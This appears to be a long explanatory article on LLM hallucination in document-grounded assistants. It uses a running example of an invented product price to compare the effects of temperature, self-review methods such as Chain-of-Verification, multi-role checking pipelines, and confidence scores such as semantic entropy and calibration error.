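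Replies are also several tokens long, and at temperature zero the software picks the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always lead to the most probable kind of reply. Suppose a model would decline 60% of the time, but its refusals begin with "Sorry", "Unfortunately" or "I", each with a probability of 20%. If the other 40% of replies all begin "The filter costs £", temperature zero selects that opening every time, even though the model would usually have declined.

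### Repeatable errors

Low temperature makes the top answer repeatable, whether it is true or not. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, the disagreement was a useful warning that the dates were unreliable. At temperature zero it would probably have given the same date three times, and a user could have mistaken the consistency for knowledge. Kalai and colleagues tried a safeguard on four leading models, which abstains when two answers to the same question disagree. At temperature zero, this safeguard would hardly ever abstain.

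The model's uncertainty is still there, but the customer can't see it. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) points out that services such as OpenAI's typically report token probabilities at temperature 1, whatever temperature the software used to pick the token. In the filter example, the reported probability of £24 would still be 34%, even though the assistant now gives that price every time.

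Raising the temperature doesn't recover the correct answer either. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 confident errors that two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, had made at temperature zero with an average token probability of at least 95%. They then had the same model answer each question ten more times at each of several higher temperatures.

| Temperature | Same wrong answer, Mistral | Same wrong answer, Qwen | Right answer, Mistral | Right answer, Qwen |
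|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94% | 96% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 87% | 4% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 68% | 72% | 7% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 50% | 12% | 11% |

At temperature 1, about 40% of the answers were neither the original error nor the right answer, so most of the changes were to another wrong answer or to something incoherent. The test can't show whether a higher temperature is better overall, because it left out the questions that the models had answered correctly at temperature 0, and extra randomness would have made some of those answers wrong. The test was also designed to use unusually persistent errors. An invented filter price with a probability of 34% would vary much more. Some of the error counts differ between the preprint's tables, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

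### A test on 172 billion tokens

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports the largest experiment on temperature and fabrication. Roig tested 35 open-weight models on questions about documents in their context, including some questions that the documents didn't answer. This setup is close to the filter case.

A program first filled a database with made-up facts and then wrote documents from templates, without using a language model. It had a record of which facts were in the documents and which were missing, so it could grade the answers without a human or an AI judge. Most questions had an answer in one document or needed facts from several. The rest were traps that asked either about people or companies that appeared nowhere in the documents or for a detail that a particular document left out. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination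 with RIKER* (Lewis, 2026), a later report on the same benchmark, gives the example of asking for a lease's early termination fee when the lease doesn't specify one. This is almost the same as asking for the price of the unlisted filter, while a question about a nonexistent company is more like asking for the copper version.

Roig measures fabrication as the error rate on these trap questions. His earlier paper, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), notes that any specific answer about something nonexistent must be invented, so the grading is hard to dispute. It also found that generating new documents with different names and dates changed the best models' accuracy by less than 2%.

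Each model answered at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with eight runs at each setting. All 35 models received collections of documents about 32,000 tokens long. Twenty-six also received 128,000 tokens, and 11 received 200,000. The experiment used more than 4,000 runs and 172 billion tokens.

#### What temperature changed

Roig compared the four temperatures in 90 configurations, each a combination of model, context length and hardware type. Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54 configurations (60%) and the least fabrication in 42 (47%). In the other 48 (53%), a higher temperature gave the least fabrication.

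Roig's conclusion that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models is too strong. Zero was best in 42 of the 90 configurations, and the 48 others are a combined total for three settings. If temperature had no effect, zero would be best in only about 22 by chance. If fabrication rose steadily with temperature in half of the configurations and fell steadily in the other half, zero would be best in 45. The actual result is close to that, and it fits the filter example, in which the same change helps or hurts depending on which answer ranks first. This is only a rough comparison, since the same model appears in several configurations.

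The effects were also small. Roig reports that at 32,000 tokens, overall accuracy typically differed by about 2 percentage points between the best and worst temperatures. In his tables, switching each model from its most accurate setting to the one where it fabricated least, including any change of hardware, lowered fabrication by 0.2 points for the median model and by 3.5 points at most.

Differences of this size are hard to separate from noise. When two servers with the same hardware ran Qwen3 235B at temperature zero, its fabrication rate was 24.0% on one and 21.6% on the other. Output can vary even at temperature zero, probably because tiny rounding differences can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks higher.

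Smaller checks also found little effect. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference in the Mount Sinai test with made-up medical terms. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested two models at temperatures 0 and 1, and the results at the two settings differed by only 0.4 points on average. Freeman and colleagues did not treat temperature as a way to reduce hallucination in their industrial study, reasoning that changing it can't supply missing facts or correct wrong ones.

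#### What the choice of model changed

The differences between models were far larger. The table shows selected models' fabrication rates at whichever temperature and hardware gave the lowest figure.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
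| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.51% | 30.62% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 78.27% | 85.76% | not tested |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate in the experiment, 1.19%. The median model fabricated on about 25% of trap questions at 32,000 tokens, and only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models were above 10%. These are the best results for each model, so a business that hasn't tested every setting can expect somewhat higher rates.

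Model size was a poor predictor of fabrication. Llama 3.1 70B fabricated more than the 8B version, which has less than an eighth as many parameters. Newer versions did not always fabricate less, either. GLM 4.6 fabricated more than GLM 4.5 at both context lengths where Roig tested the two, and it fabricated on most of the trap questions at 200,000 tokens.

A model could fabricate rarely and still answer correctly. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B found facts in a single document about equally well, at 91.5% and 90.2%, but they fabricated on 3.4% and 49.5% of the trap questions, respectively. GLM 4.5 found 97.7% of the facts, so its low fabrication rate can't have come from declining every question. If a shop's questions resembled Roig's, replacing Llama 3.1 70B with GLM 4.5 would reduce fabrication far more than adjusting the temperature could. A test that asked only for listed prices would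 not show most of the difference between the models.

Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a company that sells AI software to businesses, and the testing firm Signal65 donated the computing power. According to the paper, all the data, including the models' raw outputs, will be released, which would let others check the results. That would be worthwhile because generative AI made the tables and, although people reviewed them, a few figures don't match. For example, GLM 4.5's fabrication rate at its most accurate setting appears as both 1.88% and 1.29%. Discrepancies of this size matter little when models differ by 77 points, but they are as large as many of the temperature effects.

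Roig ran the experiment in late 2025, when some of the models were already more than a year old, and newer models handle long documents better. In June 2026, Lewis, who works for Signal65 and wrote his report in partnership with Kamiwaza, found three models that answered more than 95% of all questions correctly at 200,000 tokens, compared with 83% for the best model in Roig's study. Overall accuracy doesn't directly measure fabrication, but some newer models may well keep fabrication below 10% on the trap questions. Lewis also found that longer documents affected models' answers to trap questions less than their ability to find facts, whereas Roig saw fabrication rise steeply in several models.

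### Where a lower temperature helps

Lower temperature does keep a model from occasionally picking a token that it rates as very unlikely. Suppose the right token competes with 50,000 others, each scoring 14 points lower. At temperature 1, each wrong token has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being picked, but together they have about a 4% chance. Their combined chance is practically zero at temperature 0.5 and about 98% at temperature 2.

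Experiments at high temperatures show this kind of breakdown. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) used a language model to estimate demand for products such as Pampers nappies, and the answers became erratic and nonsensical above a temperature of 1.8. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had models imitate people in business experiments at temperatures from 0.5 to 4.0, and reported that high settings often led to hallucinations. Both results are good reasons not to run an assistant at a temperature of 2, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of lowering it from 1 to 0, the choice most teams face.

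Unlikely tokens matter more in long outputs. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a slip of this kind, a 20-token reply has about a 2% chance of containing one, and a 500-token report has about a 39% chance. But removing unlikely tokens does not remove the £24, because it is the model's most likely answer.

Low temperature also helps when the model has the right price. Suppose again that 950 of 1,000 customers ask about listed prices, and that a listed price raises the score of the right answer to 5.5. With the weaker instruction, the filter assistant would do as follows:

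| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Right price given, of 950 listed | 867 | 950 |
| Wrong price given, of 950 listed | 48 | 0 |
| Listed price withheld, of 950 listed | 35 | 0 |
| Price invented, of 50 unlisted | 36 | 50 |

At temperature zero, the assistant invents a price for every unlisted product, but the total number of false prices falls from 84 to 50. These numbers are hypothetical, and a capable model would probably make far fewer mistakes with listed prices at temperature 1. The example still shows how temperature zero can improve overall accuracy while making fabrication worse, which could help explain why it won more often on accuracy than on fabrication in Roig's study.

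Low temperature also reduced fabrication in some of Roig's configurations. On Nvidia hardware, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated on 6.35% of trap questions at temperature zero, and the rate rose gradually to 8.43% as the temperature increased. On AMD hardware, its rate was 14.38% at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Roig suspects the rate was higher there because the model ran on an older version of the software. If he is right, the software version affected the rate several times as much as temperature did.

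The effect of lowering the temperature can also reverse when a business adds other controls. In the résumé-rewriting experiment in *Grounded Optimization* (Indukuri and Agrawal, 2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 increased hallucinations from 1.80 to 2.48 per résumé without any safeguards, but reduced them from 0.24 to 0.12 with instructions and checks in place. The experiment used only 25 résumés, so these differences could be noise. In the filter example, too, low temperature helps only once the instruction is strong enough.

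### Models with a fixed or recommended setting

A shop may not be able to lower the temperature. Fan and colleagues could not set it for the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 models they tested. They could have changed it for Gemini 3 but kept the default of 1.0, as Google advises. In the guidance they quote, Google says that it optimised the model's reasoning for that setting and that a lower one could cause "looping or degraded performance", particularly in complex mathematics or reasoning.

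Looping means a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. At temperature zero, the model cannot stop repeating a phrase once repetition becomes the most probable continuation. At higher temperatures, it will eventually pick a different token, which may end the loop.

Roig measured this by counting replies that hit the length limit. These were rare at 32,000 tokens, became more common with longer documents, and were nearly always most common at temperature zero. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B hit the limit on 14% of questions at temperature zero and 2% at temperature 1. For GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, the rates were 2.59% and 0.05%. Roig calculates that even GLM 4.7's 0.29% rate at 128,000 tokens would mean about 640 failed questions a month for 1,000 users who each ask ten a day. He suggests a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise.

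These results fit Google's warning, although the loops Roig found occurred with long documents and Google is most concerned about difficult reasoning. A reasoning model writes a long text before it answers, so it may get stuck in a similar way. Its developer has probably also trained it on text sampled with some randomness, so running at temperature zero would be unlike most of its training. Fan and colleagues don't give OpenAI's reason for fixing the temperature, but it may be similar.

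Loops should be rare for a shop's assistant that reads one short product page, but with the temperature fixed at 1.0, the shop can't judge the assistant by a single reply.

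## Experiments in which a model reviews its own answer

A shop that can't change its assistant's temperature setting can still have the assistant check each reply before the customer sees it. This self-review could help if a model can recognise a mistake more easily than it can avoid one, even without new information. Researchers have tested several kinds of self-review, and the results depend heavily on the procedure.

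The simplest procedure is to ask the model "Are you sure?" after it answers. Suppose the filter assistant has just invented a price of £24. The question adds no information about the price, so it can only make the assistant more or less likely to keep its answer. The assistant may repeat £24, say that the price isn't listed, or switch to another invented price, such as £19. If £24 had been on the product page, the same question could have made it withdraw a correct price.

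In a second procedure, the model critiques its answer by listing the problems, then answers again with that list in its context. A useful critique of the filter reply would point out that the product page shows no price, but the model might instead suggest mentioning delivery costs, which would not help.

In the third, called Chain-of-Verification, the model turns the claims in its answer into questions and answers them without seeing what it wrote the first time.

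### Early experiments with critique and revision

The best-known negative results come from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had models answer a question, then review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. The table shows the percentage of right answers on multiple-choice questions about common sense and on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that the models had to answer from memory. It leaves out the arithmetic problems they also tested, which a model can check by working them out again.

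| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, common sense | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

In the first review, GPT-3.5 must have abandoned about half of its right answers to the common-sense questions, or more if it also corrected some wrong ones. Huang and colleagues think it switched to wrong options because they looked relevant and the prompt had just told it to look for problems. An invented price would look relevant in the same way. GPT-4 kept more of its answers, but review didn't improve them. Its drop from 49% to 43% on HotpotQA could be due to chance, because the test had only 100 questions.

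Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-review. Huang and colleagues found that some of them had used the correct answers to decide when to stop reviewing, which prevents a model from abandoning a right answer. With that help, GPT-4's HotpotQA score rose from 49% to 59%, but a system that already had the correct answer wouldn't need the model to review its own.

Another reported gain from review came from a weak first prompt. On a constrained-writing task, review raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 when the researchers used the original prompts. When they moved the full requirements from the review prompt into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and review lowered the score to 75.1. If a shop plans to add a review step that checks whether a price is on the product page, it therefore makes sense to first try putting that requirement in the system prompt, which costs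 less to run and may work better.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They also found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself on general tasks when the only feedback came from prompting the same model. Reliable outside feedback and large-scale training for self-correction both helped. They made an exception for tasks unusually well suited to self-review, such as those whose answers break into parts that the model can check separately, and gave Chain-of-Verification as an example.

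Kamoi and colleagues also call a comparison unfair if the reviewer has information that could have improved the first answer. For example, if only the reviewer can search the web, a better final answer may be evidence that searching helps but little evidence that reviewing does. This distinction matters for most systems that companies sell as self-checking.

### Chain-of-Verification, step by step

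Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps, each of which uses the same model. For the filter they would go as follows:

1. The assistant drafts a reply saying that the filter costs £24.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test it, such as "What does the replacement filter cost?"
3. It answers each question in a separate request that doesn't contain the draft.
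4. It compares the new answers with the draft and writes a final reply.

The third step keeps the model from copying its own mistake, but it doesn't supply the missing price. With the probabilities invented for the filter example, at temperature 1, the fresh answer is a made-up price 72% of the time, as often as the draft, so replacing the draft with it doesn't reduce fabrication.

Fabrication falls from 72% to about 19% if the assistant declines whenever the two answers disagree, because two independent draws give the same invented price about 19% of the time. But when the right price is on the page, the share of customers who get it falls from 91% to 83%, because a different second answer now blocks a correct first one. Like Kalai and colleagues' two-answer safeguard, this check would catch almost nothing at temperature zero.

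Dhuliawala and colleagues' gains came from asking the model easier questions, not from random variation between answers, since the model always picked its most probable token. When asked to name politicians born in New York, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton, but when asked where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago. In the main experiments, which used the open model Llama 65B, only about 17% of the names in the model's first lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly.

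The table shows the average number of wrong and right items per answer for the versions with the best precision on each task. The biography figures are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's averages.

| Task | Wrong before | Wrong after | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People of a given profession born in a given city | 2.95 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Members of a Wikipedia category | 4.05 | 1.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
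| Facts in a biography | 7.3 | 3.5 | 9.3 | 8.8 |

These reductions are large, and on the last two tasks the model lost few correct items. On the first task, it removed about three-quarters of the wrong names but also more than a third of the right ones. The researchers describe this drop in right names as relatively small.

Hiding the draft from the model while it answered the verification questions raised the share of correct final names on the first task from 29% to 36%. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim put to it as a yes-or-no question, whether or not the claim was true. This is a reason to doubt that asking "Are you sure it's £24?" is a good check. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar bias towards "yes" in Gemma 2 2B.

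Llama 65B is an old model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so newer models may gain more or less from Chain-of-Verification. The more serious problem for the shop is that a single price doesn't break down into easier questions, so checking it means repeating the customer's question, "What does the filter cost?" The method should help more with a long reply that compares six filters, where the model may know each fact but mix them up.

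### Why the reviewer accepts the same mistake

A model reviewing its own answer has the same training, and usually the same context, as when it wrote the answer. A proofreader can catch another writer's error because the two people know different things. When the filter assistant reviews its reply, it still doesn't have the price, and £24 still looks like a normal price for a filter.

A reviewer can, however, check arithmetic by redoing it. If the assistant writes that three £24 filters cost £68, the reviewer can multiply again and get £72. It cannot recalculate the £24 price in the same way, so a reviewer that is excellent at catching wrong totals may still pass every made-up price that goes into them. Success on mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer will catch invented prices.

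Adding more copies of the reviewer can make an answer look more reliable than it is. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, warn that models with the same biases can pass on the same error, which then appears to have strong agreement behind it. A different company's model would have different gaps in its knowledge, so it could catch some errors about well-known facts, but it would also lack the price of this shop's filter.

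Even without knowing the price, the reviewer should be able to notice that nothing in its context supports £24, provided it has the product page. But it may still accept the draft. *MARCH*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, uses the term "confirmation bias" for this problem, in which a model that checks an answer against retrieved documents can reproduce the original answer's errors.

### Errors that models correct only for other people

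A model sometimes fails to correct an error in its own answer even though it can correct the same error elsewhere. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated this problem from missing knowledge by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued. In one example, a model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it came from the user, but not when it was in the model's own reply.

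Tsui measured the difference like this:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

On one set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the user had made the error and 1.9% when the model had made it. Its blind spot, the relative drop between those two rates, was therefore 97%. The average blind spot for 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of about 41%.

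The result may not show a model favouring its own work, because Tsui planted the errors and the models hadn't written them. The two conditions also differ in whether the model is continuing a reply or starting a new one, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this from the effect of whose error it is. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and hardly ever show someone making a mistake and then correcting it.

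This suggests a simple improvement to the shop's software, which could send the draft to the model in a new request, as text to check, instead of asking the model to reconsider in the same conversation. But the improvement may be small for factual errors. Tsui also collected factual errors that two small models had made on their own and showed each model its own errors as if a user had written them. Qwen 2.5 7B corrected 5.3% of its 76 errors, and Llama 3.1 8B corrected 10.8% of its 130.

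We would expect these low figures if the reviewer lacks the same facts the writer lacked, but they don't prove it, because a model could also fail to use a fact it has. The test also required the right answer, so a model that recognised an error without knowing the correction got no credit. Recognising the error would be enough for the shop, since the assistant could then withhold the price.

#### Reasoning models

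Models trained to reason at length review their answers as they write, and Tsui found that they had little or no blind spot. Their training data are full of words such as "Wait" and "But", which suggests they have learned to interrupt themselves. Models without this training can also correct themselves. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), every model tested recovered from some errors planted in mathematical solutions. One corrected a discount from 50% to 30%, which was possible because the question gave the right number. A model could correct a price this way only if the price were listed.

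*PHRBench* (2026) tested whether 18 models accepted, worked around or corrected a hallucinated premise once it had entered the reasoning. Larger models corrected it more often, but a correction didn't guarantee a right answer. In 11 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of responses both corrected the premise and reached the right answer. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, did both in 24.91% of responses. The other responses weren't necessarily wrong, since a model that worked around the premise could still have answered correctly.

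Reasoning may also have drawbacks. In *AbstentionBench*, two models with extra training in reasoning abstained much less often than the models they were built from. However, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources on this kind of trade-off and found no matched comparison showing that a particular intervention improved reasoning while making facts less reliable. So it would be premature to assume that a reasoning model is worse for the shop, or that its habit of checking itself makes a separate check unnecessary.

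### What a weak reviewer lets through

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are fabricated, and a reviewer blocks any answer it rejects. The reviewers below are hypothetical, and each wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 good answers.

| Share of fabrications caught | Good answers lost | Fabrications released | All answers released | Fabricated share of released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
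| No reviewer | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| 60% | 45 | 40 | 895 | 4.5% |
| 20% | 45 | 80 | 935 | 8.6% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 950 | 10.0% |

The reviewer that catches 60% of fabrications cuts the share of fabricated answers among those customers see by more than half, and it blocks more bad answers than good ones. The one that catches 20% blocks 45 good answers to stop 20 bad ones. The last reviewer rejects good and bad answers at the same rate, so blocking one reply in twenty at random would work just as well for the shop.

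If a reviewer caught only 10.8% of errors, the share that Llama 3.1 8B corrected in Tsui's factual test, about 9.4% of the released answers would still be fabricated. A reviewer that only has to reject errors might do better, for the reason given above.

A second review will probably catch a smaller share of fabrications than the first, because the reviewer has already accepted the 40 that remain and is likely to accept most of them again. Only if it also caught 60% would the number fall to 16. Each additional review may also reject some more good answers.

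### A comparison of consumer-law chatbots

*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) compared five designs for a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on complaints. This is closer to the shop's situation than a quiz is, because every design retrieved legal documents and was supposed to rely on them. The plain chatbot sometimes went beyond the documents, and in one conversation it gave phone numbers for a consumer commission in the state of Tripura that appeared in none of them.

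All five designs in the main comparison ran on Llama 3.1 8B:

- The plain chatbot rewrote the customer's question, retrieved documents and answered.
- The prompt-engineered version also had an instruction to stay within the documents and not speculate.
- The editor took a reply from the prompt-engineered version and revised it in an additional step.
- The fact-checker split that reply into separate claims, compared each with the documents, and rewrote it.
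- The agent design divided the work between a receptionist, a paralegal, a lawyer and a drafter, all played by the model.

| Design | Model calls per reply | Hallucinations per turn | Chats with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 0.82 | 60% |
| Prompt-engineered | 2 | 0.77 | 63% |
| Fact-checker | 4 | 0.59 | 50% |
| Editor | 3 | 0.45 | 57% |
| Agents | 3 | 0.42 | 47% |

The instruction alone slightly lowered hallucinations per turn, but the share of chats with at least one hallucination went up. The editor had 42% fewer hallucinations per turn than the prompt-engineered version whose replies it revised. Since both had the same documents, this reduction appears to come from review rather than added information. The same explanation applies to the fact-checker's 24% reduction.

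The agent design did best, but it has no separate reviewing step, so its result supports dividing up the work rather than self-review. The paralegal did the retrieving and may have found different documents, which could also have contributed to the result.

The measurements are rough. The percentages are consistent with 30 chats per design, which would mean the best and the plain designs differed by only four chats. Another model played the customer, and a third system, also built on a language model, counted the hallucinations. When people checked this detector on other chats, only about 55% of the statements it flagged were real hallucinations. An editor could therefore have improved its score by removing harmless details, without reducing fabrication. Anaokar and colleagues also don't report how much correct advice the editing removed.

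Even so, the editor's result is consistent with the earlier failures. On HotpotQA, GPT-4 could check its answers only against its memory, while the legal editor could compare a phone number with the documents it was given. A shop's reviewer could do the same with a product page.

### Five roles and a web search

*Trust but Verify* (Osama, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger reduction, but the experiment changed more than the review step. The researchers wrote 103 multiple-choice medical questions whose expected answer was a drug that regulators had since withdrawn, banned or given their most serious warning. Five open models answered the questions directly and then in a system in which one model played five roles.

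Rofecoxib, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004, shows how the system works. A router decides that the question is medical and passes it to a clinician, which recommends rofecoxib. An extractor turns the recommendation into a drug name and a condition. A safety auditor receives web search results about the drug and marks it unsafe, and the clinician tries again with rofecoxib on a list of banned drugs. After up to three retries, the system declines to recommend anything. (The fifth role handles ordinary conversation.)

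When the models answered directly, they made recommendations that the researchers count as unsafe on 90% to 99% of the questions. With the five roles, this fell to between 36% and 41%.

The auditor has search results that the first answer lacked, so this isn't self-review in the strict sense. If a model's training data predates rofecoxib's withdrawal, reviewing the answer without a search can't reveal the withdrawal. Osama and colleagues report no run with the search turned off, so their results don't show how much the five roles would have achieved without it. By Kamoi and colleagues' standard, a fair comparison would also give the model the search results for its first answer.

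The two set-ups also had different instructions. In the direct test, the prompt told the model to explain why "the correct option" was correct and to finish by naming it, which gave the model little opportunity to decline. In the five-role system, the clinician could state that no safe option existed. Part of the improvement may therefore come from permission to abstain, which can be added to a prompt in one sentence.

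Some evidence suggests that search results alone aren't enough. When the researchers tried a few of the questions on commercial models with web browsing, some models still chose a withdrawn drug. In one example, GPT-5.3 mentioned the withdrawal and recommended the drug anyway. A separate auditor could help by making the model act on what it has found, but the few published examples can't show how often models fail to do so.

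The system still chose the expected, now-discouraged drug on 26% to 34% of the questions, even with a search and three chances to reconsider. Some of those drugs may have carried only a warning, and the auditor could reasonably have passed them because it was meant to check for bans and withdrawals. The test also doesn't show how many good recommendations the auditor would block, because none of the questions had a safe expected answer.

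## Tests of confidence scores

A confidence score lets the shop choose how high an answer must score before a customer sees it, whereas a reviewer that only passes or blocks each reply gives the shop little control over how strict the review is. The score can be a percentage that the model states, the probability of the tokens in its answer, or how closely several answers to the same question agree.

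### Stated percentages

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. The filter assistant might reply that the price is £24 and that it is 90% confident. This works with any model and takes only one reply, but the model generates the "90%" in the same way as the "£24", and the product page supports neither figure.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tested the confidence scores that five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gave for their answers. Most scores were between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. On a set of school mathematics problems, the models were right much less often than their scores implied. The researchers suggest that models may be imitating the way people talk about confidence.

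### Token probabilities

Software can also read the probability the model gave its answer, such as the 34% for £24 in the filter example. A real reply has several tokens, so the software has to combine their probabilities. One comparison method in *I-CALM* (2026), a study of when models should withhold answers, takes the geometric mean. For six tokens, this is the sixth root of the product of their probabilities.

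Suppose the reply has five routine tokens with a probability of 99% each and a price token with a probability of 34%. The geometric mean is 83%, because the five routine tokens raise it well above the price token's probability. The product is 32%, and the shop could also use the price token's probability alone.

Even the price token's probability measures how expected the wording is, not whether the claim is true. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false sentence in which every word fits the words around it. Conversely, a model that is certain of a price can split its probability among "£24", "£24.00" and "24 pounds", so each wording gets a low probability.

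Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all its token probabilities, but *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial services often restrict them. Access also changes over time. According to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI did not expose GPT-4's probabilities at first but later did. A shop therefore has to check what its provider offers for the exact model it uses.

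### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that makes up a price may make up a different one next time. Farquhar and colleagues turn this into a score called semantic entropy. They ask the model the same question ten times at temperature 1, group the answers by meaning, and measure how widely the answers spread over the groups:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_i P(C_i)\ln P(C_i)$$

Here $C_i$ is a group of answers with the same meaning and $P(C_i)$ is its probability. If the service doesn't provide token probabilities, the share of answers in each group can replace $P(C_i)$. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version works about as well.

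Suppose ten replies about the filter all state a price:

| Price | Wordings in the group | Replies | Share | −share × ln(share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £24 | "£24", "£24.00", "twenty-four pounds" | 5 | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| £19 | "£19", "It costs £19" | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| £29 | "£29", "29 pounds" | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Total | | 10 | 1.0 | 1.030 |

The semantic entropy is 1.03. It would be zero if all ten replies gave the same price and 2.30 if each gave a different one. Without grouping the replies by meaning, ten differently worded replies would score 2.30 even if they all gave the price as £24.

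The software groups the answers by using another language model to check whether any two imply each other. In one of the paper's examples, it wrongly flagged a correct answer. Some answers gave a television service's launch date as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998, and the software put these in separate groups.

Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, meaning that a random correct answer was scored as more certain than a random wrong one 79% of the time. Entropy without grouping had an AUC of 0.69. The models were small or medium-sized, dated from around 2023, and answered from memory. The questions had known answers. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well semantic entropy works when a model is asked for a price that is missing from a supplied page.

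SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method, compares one reply with other sampled replies. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) describes a version in which a separate model estimates how likely the reply and a sample are to contradict each other. If the assistant's main reply was £24, five of the ten samples above contradict it.

Repeated sampling costs money because taking ten samples requires generating and comparing ten more replies. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes semantic entropy as expensive and proposes a cheaper way to estimate it.

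#### When every reply gives the same false price

If all ten replies give the same wrong price, £22, because fifty old web pages listed it, the semantic entropy is zero and the wrong price gets the best possible score. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), about 12% of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, were identical in all ten runs. Huang and colleagues found that agreement among repeated answers barely separated right from wrong when the average token probability was at least 95%. The AUC was 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B, where 0.5 is chance.

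### Calibration and ranking

Confidence scores can be tested for calibration and for ranking. They are calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They rank well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, which AUC measures. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 60%. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but they can't be used to decide which answers to withhold.

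The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. Consider an invented assistant that answers 1,000 questions:

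| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 400 | 95% | 320 | 80% |
| 70% to 89% | 300 | 80% | 170 | 57% |
| Below 70% | 300 | 60% | 110 | 37% |

The gaps are about 15, 23 and 23 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.20. The AUC is 0.70 if answers in the same row count as ties.

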